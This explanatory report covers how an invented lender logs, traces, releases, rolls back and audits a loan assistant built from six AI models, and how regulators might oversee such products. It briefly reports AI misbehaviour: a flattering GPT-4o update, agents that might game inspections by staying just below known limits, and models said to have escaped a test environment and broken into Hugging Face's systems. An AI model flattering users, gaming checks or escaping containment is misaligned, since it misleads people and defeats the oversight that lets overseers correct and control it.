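Few banks systematically review their generative AI logs. Roughly half of those in Risk.net's study keep logs mainly for audits or investigations of failures, according to WatersTechnology's *A third of banks do not maintain logs for GenAI models*. Only one bank in the study, a specialist European lender, reviews a complete record of prompts and outputs. If nobody reads a log, a missing field may go unnoticed until an investigation needs it. A bank can guard against this by picking an old case each month and having someone outside the team reconstruct it from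 its logs.

The log is cheap to store, since 20,000 applications a year take up about 204 gigabytes if each produces 10 megabytes of scans and 200 kilobytes of text. Protecting privacy is harder because the log contains payslips and bank statements. The lender can store each scan once, refer to it elsewhere by its hash, and record who opens it. It also has to decide when to delete records. The AI Act generally requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but someone with a four-year loan may complain much later. One compromise is to keep everything until the time limit for complaints has passed, then delete the documents and keep only the versions and hashes.

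If the vendor runs the document reader on its own computers, the lender cannot access part of the log. The lender should keep its own copy of everything it sends to the vendor and receives back. Its contract should require the vendor to return the reader's exact version and a request number with every answer, and to keep the matching records for as long as the lender keeps its own.

### Reading the log and replaying the case

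The simplest way to find the cause of a failure is to read the log backwards to the first wrong figure. This works well if the scan shows an income of €3,200 and the reader's output shows €2,300, but less well when the models exchange prose. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for teams of AI agents, showed that failed runs often finish without an error message and that AI judges reading the same results can disagree about the cause.

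In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) make the more basic objection that someone reading a finished log can't tell what caused a failure from what merely happened alongside it. If a summary left out a bank statement and the letter was wrong, the omission looks like the cause, but hundreds of correct letters may have followed similar omissions.

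The lender tests the suspicion with a replay. It restores the case to the point just before the summary, substitutes a corrected summary, and runs the rest of the assistant. If the letter now comes out right, the original summary contributed to the failure.

A language model's output varies from run to run, so the letter might have come out right on a second attempt even without the correction. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) therefore runs each case five times with the correction and five times with the original action, then subtracts the second success rate from the first. If the letter is right in four of five runs with a corrected summary and in one of five with the original, the correction's measured effect is 80 minus 20, or 60 percentage points.

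The replay also has to start from the same state as the original run, and a snapshot can miss part of that state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved snapshots of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. Five copies restored from one snapshot always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots didn't include the current position in the computer's sequence of random numbers, and saving it removed every difference. The experiment used no language model, and the final result was the same in every case, so it's unclear how much such differences matter in practice. Still, the lender should compare its replays with the original log as well as with each other. An exact replay may be impossible with a rented model, in which case the lender can only compare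 success rates over many runs.

### One hundred wrong letters

Suppose the invented lender collects 100 letters that gave refused applicants a wrong reason. Staff replay each one twice, correcting the summary in one replay and the letter in the other.

When staff correct a model's output, they should write what a careful person would have produced from the same input the model had. If they replaced each bad letter with a perfect one instead, the letter writer would look responsible for all 100, because nothing after it changes the text. The summary affects the letter only through the loan officer, who reads it and notes a reason for the refusal, so the replay also needs an officer who hasn't seen the case before.

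| What puts the letter right | Letters |
|---|---|
| Correcting the summariser, but not the letter writer | 35 |
| Correcting the letter writer, but not the summariser | 20 |
| Correcting either one | 20 |
| Neither correction alone | 25 |

Correcting the summariser fixes 55 letters and correcting the letter writer fixes 40, but 20 letters appear in both counts, so the two corrections together fix 75. Those 20 letters might have gone wrong because the summary listed two incomes without dates, the officer noted only "income too low", and the letter writer picked the older figure. Either a clearer summary or a letter writer that checked the dates in the file would have prevented the mistake.

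Neither model is the sole cause of those 20 letters. Some of the 25 letters that neither correction fixes will contain two separate mistakes, and others will have other causes, such as a misread payslip or last year's lending rule.

The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains of a group among its members, is one way to share out the blame. Let v(S) be the number of letters that come right when the lender corrects every model in the set S. For a product with n models in the set N, model i's share is

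φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other models. In words, the lender imagines correcting the models one after another, counts how many more letters come right when it reaches model i, and averages this over every possible order.

With only the summariser and the letter writer there are two orders. Suppose correcting both fixes 85 letters, ten more than the two separate corrections reach. The summariser adds 55 if it goes first and 85 − 40 = 45 if it goes second, so its share is 50. The letter writer adds 40 or 30, so its share is 35. The other 15 letters have causes elsewhere. Other reasonable rules give different answers:

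| Rule | Summariser | Letter writer |
|---|---|---|
| Blame the earliest model whose correction is enough | 55 | 20 |
| Blame the latest model whose correction is enough | 35 | 40 |
| Shapley value | 50 | 35 |

On the same evidence, the letter writer does much better than the summariser under the first rule and worse under the second. The choice of rule should therefore depend on what the lender wants to know. If it has time to repair only one model, it should probably choose the summariser, because that repair alone would fix more letters. If it wants a final safeguard, the relevant number is the 40 letters that a more careful letter writer would have saved.

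The Shapley value looks more neutral, but it doesn't distinguish between two situations that call for different repairs. It splits responsibility for a letter equally between the two models both when either correction would have been enough and when both were necessary. In the first situation the lender can repair whichever model is cheaper to repair, and in the second, repairing only one achieves nothing. The value also takes a lot of computation. Six models have 2⁶ = 64 possible sets of corrections, so running each set five times on 100 letters would take 32,000 replays. The table of which corrections fix which letters takes far less computation and is more helpful to whoever does the repairs.

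### How well software finds the culprit

Researchers have tried to automate the tracing of failures, mostly in teams of AI agents that converse with each other. These agents often run on the same model with different instructions, so they only partly resemble a chain of separately trained specialist models.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the standard dataset for tracing failures. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems, most of which an algorithm had assembled from GPT-4o agents. Three experts spent 84 hours marking the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, meaning the earliest step that, if corrected, would have led to success. The researchers then asked language models to identify both from the logs. The best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the step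 was right only 14.2% of the time. On the shorter logs, choosing a step at random would have been right 19% of the time.

Scores have risen considerably since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first maps which steps used information from which earlier ones, then traces how a suspected error spread. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) lets a model build and explore such a map. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks at each handoff whether an agent introduced an error or passed one on. In its example, one agent correctly finds that the two US presidents' birthplaces furthest apart are Braintree and Honolulu, the next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reaches the final answer.

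| Method | Failures | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best methods | Who&When, 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When, 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Bakish and colleagues | Who&When, 125 from algorithm-built teams | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues | Who&When, 58 from a hand-built team | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Guo and colleagues | A team organised as a pipeline, with planted errors | 65.4% | 65.4% |
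| Deng and colleagues | Who&When Pro, 300 with planted errors | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The planted errors in the last two rows are easier to trace than natural failures. In Deng and colleagues' tests, a model that was simply shown the whole log found about 70% of the planted errors but less than 18% of the natural ones. The pipeline most resembles the lender's assistant in structure, and the best method still blamed the wrong agent there about a third of the time.

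Reorganising a log can improve failure tracing more than using a better model. When Bakish and colleagues grouped consecutive steps by the same agent in the logs they gave Claude Sonnet 4, its accuracy in finding the faulty step rose from 20.6% to 48.4%. By contrast, *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found no consistent gain from using larger models with direct prompts. The lender should therefore store its records by model and handoff instead of as one long stream of text.

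The answers in these datasets are uncertain too. Zhang and colleagues' experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first judgements. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), all three annotators chose the same point of failure in 73.88% of cases.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that a rule that always blamed the last step, without reading anything, matched the official answer 67% to 96% of the time on their data. They also replayed 596 failed customer-service runs, looking for a step after which success was no longer possible, and found one in only 66 of them (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent had given up while the task was still achievable. Several published methods clearly beat the last-step rule on other datasets, but a high score means little until someone has compared the method with that rule.

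Canale and Soulis score a diagnosis by whether the correction it proposes works, not by whether it matches an official answer. In a simulated online shop's back office, small models had failed 62 tasks in a repeatable way, and 13 leading models each had one chance to replace a single action. Grok 4.7 did best, raising the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo, but the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. In a second test, five models watched runs as they happened and could step in once. GPT-6.1 Sol was the worst at preventing failures, although it was among the best at repairing them afterwards. A model that explains old mistakes well may therefore not make a good checker for the lender.

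Knowing what kind of failure occurred can be as useful as knowing which agent caused it. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied 150 logs closely to develop a list of 14 kinds of failure in design, coordination and verification. For example, an agent may ignore what another told it or fail to ask for clarification. The researchers then published more than 1,600 labelled logs from seven agent frameworks. Such labels describe patterns but can't prove what caused a particular failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that verification failures were common even in successful runs. The list also assumes that the agents share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds kinds of failure that arise only when agents work for different parties and keep information private, a situation closer to that of a product with models from several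 firms.

For now, automated methods seem more useful for finding which model fails most often than for deciding what caused a particular failure. Even Zhang and colleagues' weak methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in the hand-built team. The lender could run such a method on every failure to decide which model to investigate first, and have a person replay the individual case before it blames the vendor or answers a complaint.

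### Releasing a new version

Repairing the summariser creates a new risk. A Basel Committee survey published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) found that gaps in change control were among the most frequently reported causes of computer incidents at banks. Managing changes was also among the most common precautions, so having a procedure isn't enough to prevent these incidents.

A staged release limits the damage. The new summariser first runs in shadow, processing real applications without anyone acting on its output. It then handles a small share of live applications, and the lender increases the share if nothing goes wrong.

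The shadow stage is important because it can expose rare mistakes much sooner than a live trial. At 20,000 applications a year, the lender receives about 385 a week. If the new version makes a serious mistake in 1% of applications, the lender needs to run it on about 300 for a 95% chance of at least one such mistake. That would take less than a week in shadow, where the new version runs on every application, but almost 16 weeks in a live trial on 5% of them. In both stages, someone has to compare the output with the documents to notice the mistake. The lender still needs the live trial to see how officers respond to the new summaries.

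The lender must also retest everything downstream of the changed model. The inventory entry for the summariser lists no downstream models, because a loan officer reads its page. The 100 letters show that the entry is misleading, since the page influences the officer's reason, which influences the letter. The lender should correct the entry, and must retest the letter writer and the checker whenever it changes the summariser.

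### Rolling back one model

If the new version fails, the lender can safely restore the old one only if the other models still work with it. Suppose the old document reader gave annual income and the new one gives monthly income, and the lender retrained its credit scorer to use monthly figures. Restoring only the old reader would make an applicant on €3,200 a month appear to earn €38,400 a month.

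A fixed format for each handoff, with the unit written beside every figure, prevents this accident. To catch less obvious ones, the lender can test six extra versions of the assistant before each release, each with one model put back to its previous version. These six cover the rollbacks the lender is most likely to need, without testing all 729 possible combinations. If two models have to go back together, restoring the complete previous release is safer than trying an untested pair.

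A rollback doesn't undo the decisions the faulty version influenced. The lender has to search its log for every case that version handled and review the refusals, which it can do only if the log records the version used in each case.

### Retiring a shared base model

Suppose the developer of the lender's base model announces a serious fault. The inventory shows that the summariser and the letter writer are both built on that model. To move them to another base, the lender has to train both again, because the two thin matrices from low-rank adaptation are corrections to one particular set of weights. It can reuse its training examples if it stored them in a form that another model can use.

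The lender should replace the summariser first, because a mistake there can lead to a wrong refusal. Until the new one is ready, officers can work from the original documents. The lender should keep an archived copy of the old base, blocked from live use, so it can still replay past decisions. It might also choose different bases for the two new models, which means more work but would stop a future fault in one base from affecting both.

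Other companies may never hear about the fault, because the developer of an open-weight model generally doesn't know who has downloaded it, let alone who has fine-tuned somebody else's version of it. Each company has to watch for announcements about the base models it uses, so the inventory should name the person who does this.

### When the supplier makes the change

When a fault is dangerous, a large supplier has the advantage that it can correct the fault for everyone at once. If dozens of companies each have to retrain their own copies, some will do so months late and others never will.

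The same power lets a supplier change how a model behaves without its customers' agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, found that the model had become excessively flattering, and withdrew the update within days. Users received both the update and its reversal without doing anything. A business that rents a model can usually ask for a dated version, which protects it from most such changes until the supplier retires that version. The supplier may still change the safeguards or software around the model.

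Unannounced changes are a particular problem for companies that test only when something changes. ProSight's *Professionals assess practice under SR 11-7* suggests that many banks prefer this approach for their lowest-risk models.

The invented lender can check for changes itself by sending the vendor's reader the same 200 payslips every week, including some difficult ones. If the reader is normally 95% accurate, it will read about 190 correctly. Its score would fall below 183 by chance only about once in 80 weeks, so a score that low is a good reason to call the vendor. If the reader's true accuracy dropped to 90%, a single weekly test would score below 183 about 70% of the time.

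### Plans for when a model fails

Banks appear to prepare more carefully for a model's launch than for its failure. *Model Risk Benchmarking* found that many have no documented failure plans for their most important (Tier 1) models. Even some large lenders with strong pre-launch testing improvise decisions about whom to alert when a model breaches its limits.

A survey of 230 US banking professionals by the information company Wolters Kluwer had a similar result. More than a third couldn't say with confidence that their bank had a way to shut off its AI models. American Banker's headline, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, overstates the results. When asked where their bank was least prepared, 34% of respondents chose shutting models off and 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators. A bank could be least prepared in one of these areas and still have some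 capability there.

A useful plan can fit on one page. For the lender's document reader, it might look like this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What triggers the plan? | Fewer than 183 of the 200 weekly payslips pass, or two applicants report a wrong income in one week |
| Who can stop the reader? | The product owner or a named deputy, without asking anyone |
| What replaces it? | The previous version, if the lender has tested it with the current scorer; otherwise staff type in the figures |
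| Who needs to know? | The vendor, the loan officers and, where the law requires it, the regulator |
| Which past cases need review? | Every refusal since the last good weekly test |

The lender should check that it has enough staff for its fallback. If typing in an applicant's figures takes ten minutes, 385 applications a week require about 64 hours of work, or nearly two full-time staff. If nobody has that time, the lender will be tempted to leave a faulty reader running. Switching the reader off for one ordinary morning, as a rehearsal, would show whether the plan works.

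## How regulators and outside auditors check such products

To confirm that a company tests, logs and rehearses well, outsiders need an independent check. A regulator can inspect the work, or the company can pay an outside auditor to do so. But most legal rules specific to AI concern the few companies that train the largest models, and they are poorly suited to a product made of many small models.

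### Why regulators start with the largest models

Large training runs are convenient to regulate. Kembery (2024) explains in the Cambridge dissertation *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* that few companies can afford one, so a regulator has few to watch. The amount of computation used in training roughly predicts a model's abilities, so officials can prepare before the model exists. Training also takes place in huge data centres, on chips from a very concentrated supply chain, which makes it hard to hide. Caputo (2025) adds that rules for companies that train large models put the burden on the firms best able to bear it rather than on users.

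Lawmakers use training compute to identify the models that concern them. The EU AI Act's thresholds are 10²³ FLOP for a general-purpose model and 10²⁵ for presumed systemic risk. California, New York and Illinois all use 10²⁶. As Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains, all three states put heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* estimates that only a few companies and models may currently meet these thresholds.

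California's law dates from September 2025. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that New York's governor signed an amended version of that state's law on 27 March 2026. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers have to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, file a report before releasing a new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

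These laws count compute one model at a time. Even if each of the invented lender's six models took as much as 10²⁴ FLOP to train, each would reach only 1% of the states' threshold. A company could combine a hundred such models, which together used as much training compute as a frontier model, and none would exceed the threshold. The lender's fine-tuning also stays far below the EU's one-third limit.

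The state laws can also apply to a small change to a very large model. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that California counts compute from both the original training and any later fine-tuning. On its face, this rule covers a lightly fine-tuned copy of any base model that already exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP, while the same change would be trivial under the EU's rule.

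These thresholds don't cover the lender, but that matters little because the state laws aim to prevent mass casualties and billion-dollar damage, and a loan assistant is very unlikely to cause either. The gap would matter much more if small models, or groups of them, became as dangerous as the largest ones.

### When ability outgrows the threshold

Kembery argued in 2024 that powerful models would become harder for regulators to see. Some would be small, some would go unreported, and some would gain abilities after training. Others would come from training on scattered computers or circulate as open weights. By one estimate that Kembery cites, from Ho and colleagues, the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every 8.4 months. An ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would then take only 10²⁵ after

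8.4 × log₂ 10 ≈ 28 months

This would take about 18 to 43 months, according to the estimate's range. Anywhere in that range, a fixed threshold would soon miss models as capable as the ones lawmakers had in mind.

Kembery admitted that progress might reach a ceiling, and that better large models might make small ones less worth building. But an example of a capable small model arrived within two months, when OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. It is a much smaller version of o1, a model released at the same time that works on a question for longer before answering. In their Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that o1-mini could beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. It almost certainly took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

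California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025).

Combining models can also create risks that can't be detected by applying a threshold to individual models or testing each one separately. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable agent that has no secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that has some. Neither may be very dangerous alone, but together they could be.

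### Many limited systems acting as one

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) take this idea much further in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means one system that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a "patchwork" of many limited agents that hand tasks to one another.

One example is a group of agents that produces a financial report. One agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third writes code to analyse them, and a coordinator assembles the result. The group can do something that none of its members can do alone. Cheap specialists make such groups economical, and shared protocols let agents find and use each other's skills. A group might improve gradually, or suddenly when somebody introduces a better coordinator. People might not notice the improvement, because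 no single model would have changed.

The hypothesis deserves attention, but there is little evidence for it. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that groups of agents can do worse than a single agent on a planning task. Models also make many of the same errors, so adding more of them may not give a group the abilities it lacks.

Part of the argument is also dated. In December 2025 Tomašev and colleagues cited the uneven skills of single models and noted that most could complete only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. The best models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If single models keep improving at that rate, one may become general before any network does.

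The hypothesis is also hard to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve a wide range of tasks beyond any member's ability, but they accept that there may be no clear moment when such a group emerges. They also count groups in which people do some of the work, as long as the agents set the goals, but they concede that human help arguably makes the idea trivial.

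The invented lender's assistant is far from this. Its six models run in a fixed order, so they can't connect to new partners or take on new tasks. An inspector should worry more about a product whose models can choose their own tools and delegate to agents outside the company. Tomašev and colleagues say their framework is for large future networks rather than today's products.

They also argue that a network might be easier to govern than a single powerful model, because outsiders can observe what agents send each other. Their proposals include an unforgeable identity that links each agent to its legal owner, tamper-proof records, and automatic controls that slow or stop agents when activity looks abnormal. But somebody would have to run these safeguards, and anyone who took control of them could switch them off.

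### Rules on the use, the company or the links

If training compute is a poor guide, lawmakers can regulate what people do with AI, which companies build it, or how those companies depend on each other.

A rule on how AI is used would apply to anyone who decides on loans with AI, whether they use one model or sixty. The EU's high-risk rules work largely this way. Supporters say such rules leave developers free to experiment. These rules fit the lender's case well, because its assistant's risk comes from its power to refuse people credit.

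Ball and Ramakrishnan object that rules on use can cover too much. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI decisions with a "material impact" on access to jobs, banking and other services. On their reading, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an assessment, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advert. They accept that assessments could be reasonable for loan decisions. Their stronger objection is that some dangerous behaviour, such as deception, arises during training, and the user can't detect or correct it.

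Another proposal is to regulate the company rather than each model. A developer that spent more than, for example, $1 billion a year on advanced AI research would have duties covering all its work, including security and staff vetting. Nobody would have to decide when a fine-tuned or recombined model counts as new, and a system of many small models would fall under the same rules as one large model. An article in Lawfare discusses a related idea, a self-regulatory body whose rules would bind every frontier developer.

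A developer might split itself into smaller companies to stay under the limit, but courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one. A more serious weakness is that dangerous abilities could spread to companies far below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that they "do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate those companies. Their proposal also excludes narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims.

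Rules on links would govern what companies owe each other when one builds on another's work. The EU's requirement for agreements with component suppliers is an early example. A stronger rule could require the developer of a base model to warn everyone downstream about a serious fault. To enforce that, a regulator would need to know who depends on whom.

### A map of who supplies whom

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) have begun to collect this information in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They started with 36 large model developers and searched Google for news of these developers' deals in each month from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract the relationships from more than 13,000 documents, processing each document twice. The full dataset covers about 9,700 organisations. A stricter version, which leaves out organisations that rarely appear, has 4,520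 organisations and 37,472 links.

The map can reveal indirect dependencies, such as ByteDance's access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft. It also shows how much activity involves a few companies. Among companies with established ties, the top 10% accounted for 80% of the total. To express this as a number of equal companies, Cen and colleagues used

1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

where each s is one company's share of the relationships. For AI models, the answer was about 28, although 1,204 companies were involved. For chips and computing it was 18, out of 740.

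These shares are based on counts of relationships in public documents, not on money. Cen and colleagues think revenue would show more concentration. They also conclude that concentration is rising, and two of their measures support this. But the equivalent number of equal-sized companies has also risen, which suggests that concentration is falling.

The entries seem fairly accurate. In a manual check of 50 relationships, 45 matched their sources in every detail, one had the wrong status, and four had sources that the researchers could no longer check. The check didn't measure how many relationships are missing. The search was in English, began with the largest developers, and couldn't find private deals, so the invented lender, its vendor and its two downloads would almost certainly be absent. For now, the map is better for seeing which suppliers many companies depend on than for tracing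 the parts of one product.

| What the rule covers | Would it reach the invented lender? | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No | Dangerous small models and combinations |
| Use | Yes, because the lender decides on loans | Faults from training that a user can't see |
| Company | Not as an AI developer, because it spends too little | Dangerous systems at smaller companies |
| Links between firms | Yes, as a buyer of models | Links that nobody has disclosed |

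For a product like the lender's, the best combination of these rules seems to be a rule on use, so that somebody answers for the loan decisions, and a rule on links, so that suppliers have to help. Rules on the company make more sense for developers whose models could cause harm on a much larger scale.

### What US bank supervisors expect

Bank supervisors have more experience with products made of several models than most AI regulators do. On 17 April 2026 three US agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on models with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2. It advises banks to assess the risk of their models together as well as individually. Combined risk can come from models that depend on each other, or from shared data, assumptions or methods that could make several fail at once.

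The guidance also applies to vendor models, even if the vendor keeps its code and data secret. The bank should understand the model's design, the data behind it and its performance, have its own staff or outsiders validate it, and then keep checking the results.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies leave banks to choose suitable controls for such systems. If the invented lender were a large US bank, the guidance would cover its assistant's credit scorer but not the summariser or the letter writer, which generate text. Whether it covered the other three models would depend on how their developers built them.

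The guidance excludes the summariser and the letter writer, even though the base model they share is the clearest example of combined risk in the assistant. A bank that followed the guidance only literally could examine its scorer thoroughly and never check the base model. The bank would be wiser to apply the principle of combined risk to the whole product.

SR 26-2 is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies won't criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

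### Who has to hire an outside auditor

Until recently, laws on advanced AI relied mostly on developers' own reports. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a shift to independent verification. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, large frontier developers must have an outside auditor check their compliance each year. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the law also covers the auditor's competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of reports. California and New York don't require such audits.

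Most companies that build products from small models won't have to hire an auditor under the Illinois law, because they haven't trained a model above the law's compute threshold. An audit might still cover the developer of a base model they use, if that developer is large enough.

Even a good audit of a base model's developer would be of little use to the lender's applicants, because the auditor wouldn't see the lender's fine-tuning, its connecting code or how its officers use the summaries. The lender would have to commission its own audit to cover those.

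### How an auditor could inspect the lender

SR 26-2 sets a useful standard for model reviewers, who need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough influence to get things changed. An auditor who helped build the assistant would fail this standard, and so would one whose findings go only to the manager responsible for it.

The auditor first decides what counts as part of the product. A part belongs in the audit if changing it could change what happens to an applicant. The lender might describe the assistant as six models and leave out the connecting code, the loan officers or a small program that sorts incoming mail. The auditor records the exact versions in use on a particular date, then checks the lender's inventory against its invoices and network logs to look for missing models.

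An auditor may not have time to examine every model equally. The auditor could inspect the three high-risk models (the scorer, the reader and the summariser) and one of the others, chosen at random without warning. The lender would have less reason to maintain the checker if it knew the auditor would always skip it. For each model inspected, the auditor repeats some of the lender's own tests and adds new cases.

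The auditor then runs complete applications through the assistant, using cases that the lender hasn't seen, because people improve whatever they expect an inspector to measure. Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI agents might similarly learn to stay just below a known limit, and they recommend hidden measures that change over time. The auditor can publish the method after the audit and still keep the cases secret for use next year.

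Tests show what the assistant does now, so the auditor also needs to trace real decisions from the past year. The choice of decisions makes a large difference. Suppose the lender handled 20,000 applications and refused 6,000, and a faulty version of the reader caused 400 of those refusals before somebody replaced it. The auditor has time to trace 60:

| Where the 60 decisions come from | Share with the fault | Chance that the auditor finds none |
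|---|---|---|
| All applications | 2% | about 30% |
| Refusals only | 6.7% | under 2% |

The auditor should take most of the sample of loan decisions from refusals, but include some approvals because a payslip-reading model that overstates incomes would lead to loans that people can't afford. The auditor, not the lender, must draw the sample. For each decision, the auditor follows the log from the original payslip to the final letter and notes any step that nobody can reconstruct.

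Some of the evidence will belong to suppliers who refuse to share it. The report should list each refusal and explain what it leaves uncertain:

| Request | Response | What the auditor did instead | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base model inside the vendor's reader | The vendor refused | Tested the reader on new payslips | Whether it shares a base with the lender's other models |
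| The training data of the lender's base model | The developer provided only a public summary | Read the summary | Whether the lender's test letters resemble the training text |
| The vendor's records for two old complaints | The vendor had deleted them | Used the lender's copies of the inputs and outputs | Which version of the reader was running |

AI auditors could report their findings the way financial auditors do. A financial auditor can give a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts except for particular matters, or decline to give an opinion if too much evidence is missing. After a qualified opinion, the lender could still use the vendor's reader, and it would know what to ask for when the contract comes up for renewal.

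### One supplier or a hundred

If every lender rented the same model, a regulator could inspect it once and learn something about all of them. But a fault in that model would reach every lender too. A simplified example shows the trade-off. Suppose 100 lenders use AI, and each separate model has a 1% chance of developing a serious fault in a year:

| How the lenders get their models | Chance of at least one fault in a year | Lenders that each fault affects |
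|---|---|---|
| All rent the same model | 1% | 100 |
| Ten shared base models, each with ten lenders | 9.6% | 10 |
| A separate model for each lender | 63% | 1 |

In all three cases, an average of one lender a year has a fault. Spreading the models out makes faults more frequent but limits how many lenders each one affects. An applicant refused by one lender can try another, unless the same fault affects them all.

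The 1% figure is the weakest assumption. A large supplier can afford better testing than a mid-sized lender, and its many customers help it discover faults. If lenders with their own models were three times as likely to have a serious fault, an average of three lenders a year would be affected instead of one. A regulator would also have to inspect a hundred models, and would probably inspect most of them badly.

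Real products are probably closest to the middle row, because firms that own their models still tend to build them on a few base models. They also share other dependencies. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to news reports collected by Cen and colleagues. A company that had replaced every OpenAI model with downloads from Hugging Face would still have depended on the site that OpenAI's models broke into.

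A financial regulator could find out how exposed its lenders are by asking each one which base models it uses, where it downloaded them and who runs them. If forty lenders named the same base model, the regulator could inspect it once, share the findings with all forty, and know whom to contact when someone finds a fault.
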